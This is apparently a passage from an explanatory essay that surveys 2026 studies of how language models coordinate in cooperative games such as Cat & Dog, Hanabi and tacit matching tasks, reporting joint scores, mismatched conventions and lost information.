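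Hayler and colleagues gave language models a game called Cat & Dog, which resembles Ann and Ben's problem with the roads. The two players, Alice and Bob, share all gains and losses. Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and loses no points either way. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can then guess the animal, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or give up for half a point.

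The light could mean "cat" or "dog", and either code would earn 10. Without an agreed code, removing the wall secures 10 − 5 = 5. If Bob will certainly guess, and *m* is the probability that he reads the light as Alice intends, Alice should use the light only when

10*m* − 10(1 − *m*) > 5, that is, when *m* > 3/4.

In one set of tests, Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs for both roles, Alice and Bob, and told them that their programs would have to work with independently written ones. They then combined the Alice part of one program with the Bob part of another. In a second version, they also gave every model a short written rule against relying on any convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one.

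| Source of the two parts | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The same program** | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| **Separate programs by the same model** | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| **Programs by different models** | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Without the rule, programs by different models did slightly worse than if Bob had guessed at random. Using the same model for both programs helped only sometimes. Separate programs by Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code and earned 10, while those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5. Each figure comes from only three pairs of programs. Many programs matched the animals to the light's states by some supposedly natural order. Some paired "cat", which comes first in the alphabet, with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean "cat". An alphabetical rule would also reverse in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

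The models made similar mistakes when they chose acts directly. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary but turned the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "on" naturally meant "dog", and they lost 10. More capable models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 6 to 11 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at the lowest reasoning effort but did so 74 per cent of the time at the highest. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always chose the safe plan.

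With the written rule, four models from different companies earned exactly 5 in every pairing. But in a ten-round version of the game, players can risk a guess early on and use the result to establish a code. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged a total of 95.8 points without the rule and 50 with it, because the rule made them take the safe option every time. The rule would not help Whiff and Poof if pushing together and holding back together were each worth 10, since every good plan would then depend on an arbitrary choice.

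Words can also distract models from a plan that is uniquely best. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, agents could meet at a lever with a payoff of 1.01 or at a lower-payoff lever marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the higher payoff, and Claude Opus 4.5's chose the arrow in all six runs. Each model's programs would have matched a partner that reasoned the same way, but not the other model's programs.

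### Matching, dividing and standing out

Copies of one model should find it easier to choose the same act than to choose different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen models in about 53,000 games. Each agent chose once, could not communicate, and knew the other players were running the same model. The experimenters shuffled the labels of the acts so that a habit of choosing the first one would not look like coordination. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the worst symmetrical equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible result.

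Most models scored above 0 in two-player games that rewarded matching. In games that rewarded different choices, several smaller models scored below −0.5 because the copies kept choosing the same act. The two most capable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored much higher across the two-player games. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test these two in teams, where the smaller models scored poorly. One team game rewarded two groups for splitting among the acts in similar proportions. The best score was only 0.13 with two acts, and the leading model's score fell to −0.12 with three.

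*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty models on the matching questions that Bardsley's group had given people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It compared models with people mainly by how often two randomly chosen players would give the same answer. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where good answers depended more on culture. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised them to the human level or above, but asking for the option most salient to humans made little difference.

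When asked only to pick an answer, with no mention of a partner, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Their advantage shrank when the task was to match a partner's answer. Much of the agreement between models may therefore just reflect similar training. Aharon and colleagues' finding that models from the same family matched more often supports this explanation.

More reasoning did not help here either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on its list. The experimenters had shuffled the lists, so two agents that both chose the first option would match no more often than by chance.

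### Lack of skill and lost information

A low joint score may mean that the agents chose incompatible plans or that they are bad at the game. Self-play helps separate these explanations. The Cat & Dog programs averaged 9.75 with themselves, so the models understood the game well enough to write a nearly perfect plan for both players. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, two agents must take turns on a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for too long. Some models wrote programs that broke the bridge even in self-play, and no partner could fully make up for that.

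In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi and found mainly a lack of skill. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, while human experts score more than 20. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the score, by about 1.7 points when Grok 3 Mini took a fifth of the turns. If conflicting conventions had been the main problem, the mixed team should have done worse than either uniform team, as Hu's separately trained agents did. However, this comparison covers only two models, and Hayler and colleagues traced most failures in a smaller version of Hanabi to mismatched conventions. For example, one player assumed that its partner hinted only at cards that would eventually be played, but the partner wasn't following that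 rule.

Agents may also lose track of information they need. Ramesh and colleagues compared games in which software listed what each player could deduce about its cards with games in which the models had to keep their own notes. Without the software's help, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower on average, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. The rules and the goal were the same in both versions, so the lower scores reflect poor record-keeping.

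*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies language models playing a version of the stag hunt in which the public record of earlier choices can be corrupted. The experimenters keep the agents' original choices separate from the choices shown to later agents, and calculate the group's result from each. This lets them tell whether agents chose badly or chose well but had their choices altered before others saw them.

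### How close a shared reward comes to a verified goal

In the games with a joint reward, the payoffs have the same structure as those of two act-utilitarians who agree about the good, but for trained agents the reward is part of the training process. A finished Hanabi agent may have many habits that earn a high score with its partner, without any goal that it could state or prove. Proof that a stranger had trained to maximize the same score would not have helped an agent predict the stranger's hints, since every pair that averaged 2.52 had trained that way. The results show that shared training rewards do not produce compatible habits, but leave open what agents would do if they could reason from verified facts about each other.

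Language models are closer to the philosophers' agents in one way, because they can read that the reward is joint and reason about a partner who has read the same thing. But telling a model to pursue a goal does not guarantee that it has that goal. Sinishaw and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own reward, and several of their games gave the players separate payoffs. In Cat & Dog the goal was explicitly joint, yet Hayler and colleagues found that the models strongly avoided giving up 5 points to remove the wall. An agent maximising only the joint score should have removed the wall unless it was more than 75 per cent confident that its code would work. The models may have overestimated this probability, or they may have given the certain loss more weight than the joint score justified. Either could lead them to use the light, so that choice does not show which explanation is correct.

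Hayler and colleagues also told each model that its partner was an identical copy. This gave the model more information than a proof of its partner's goal would, because a copy with the same instructions should have both the same goal and the same way of making decisions. That information could have justified using the light if the model had a consistent idea of which code was natural. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent, but it turned the light on whether the animal was a cat or a dog, so its partner could learn nothing from the signal.
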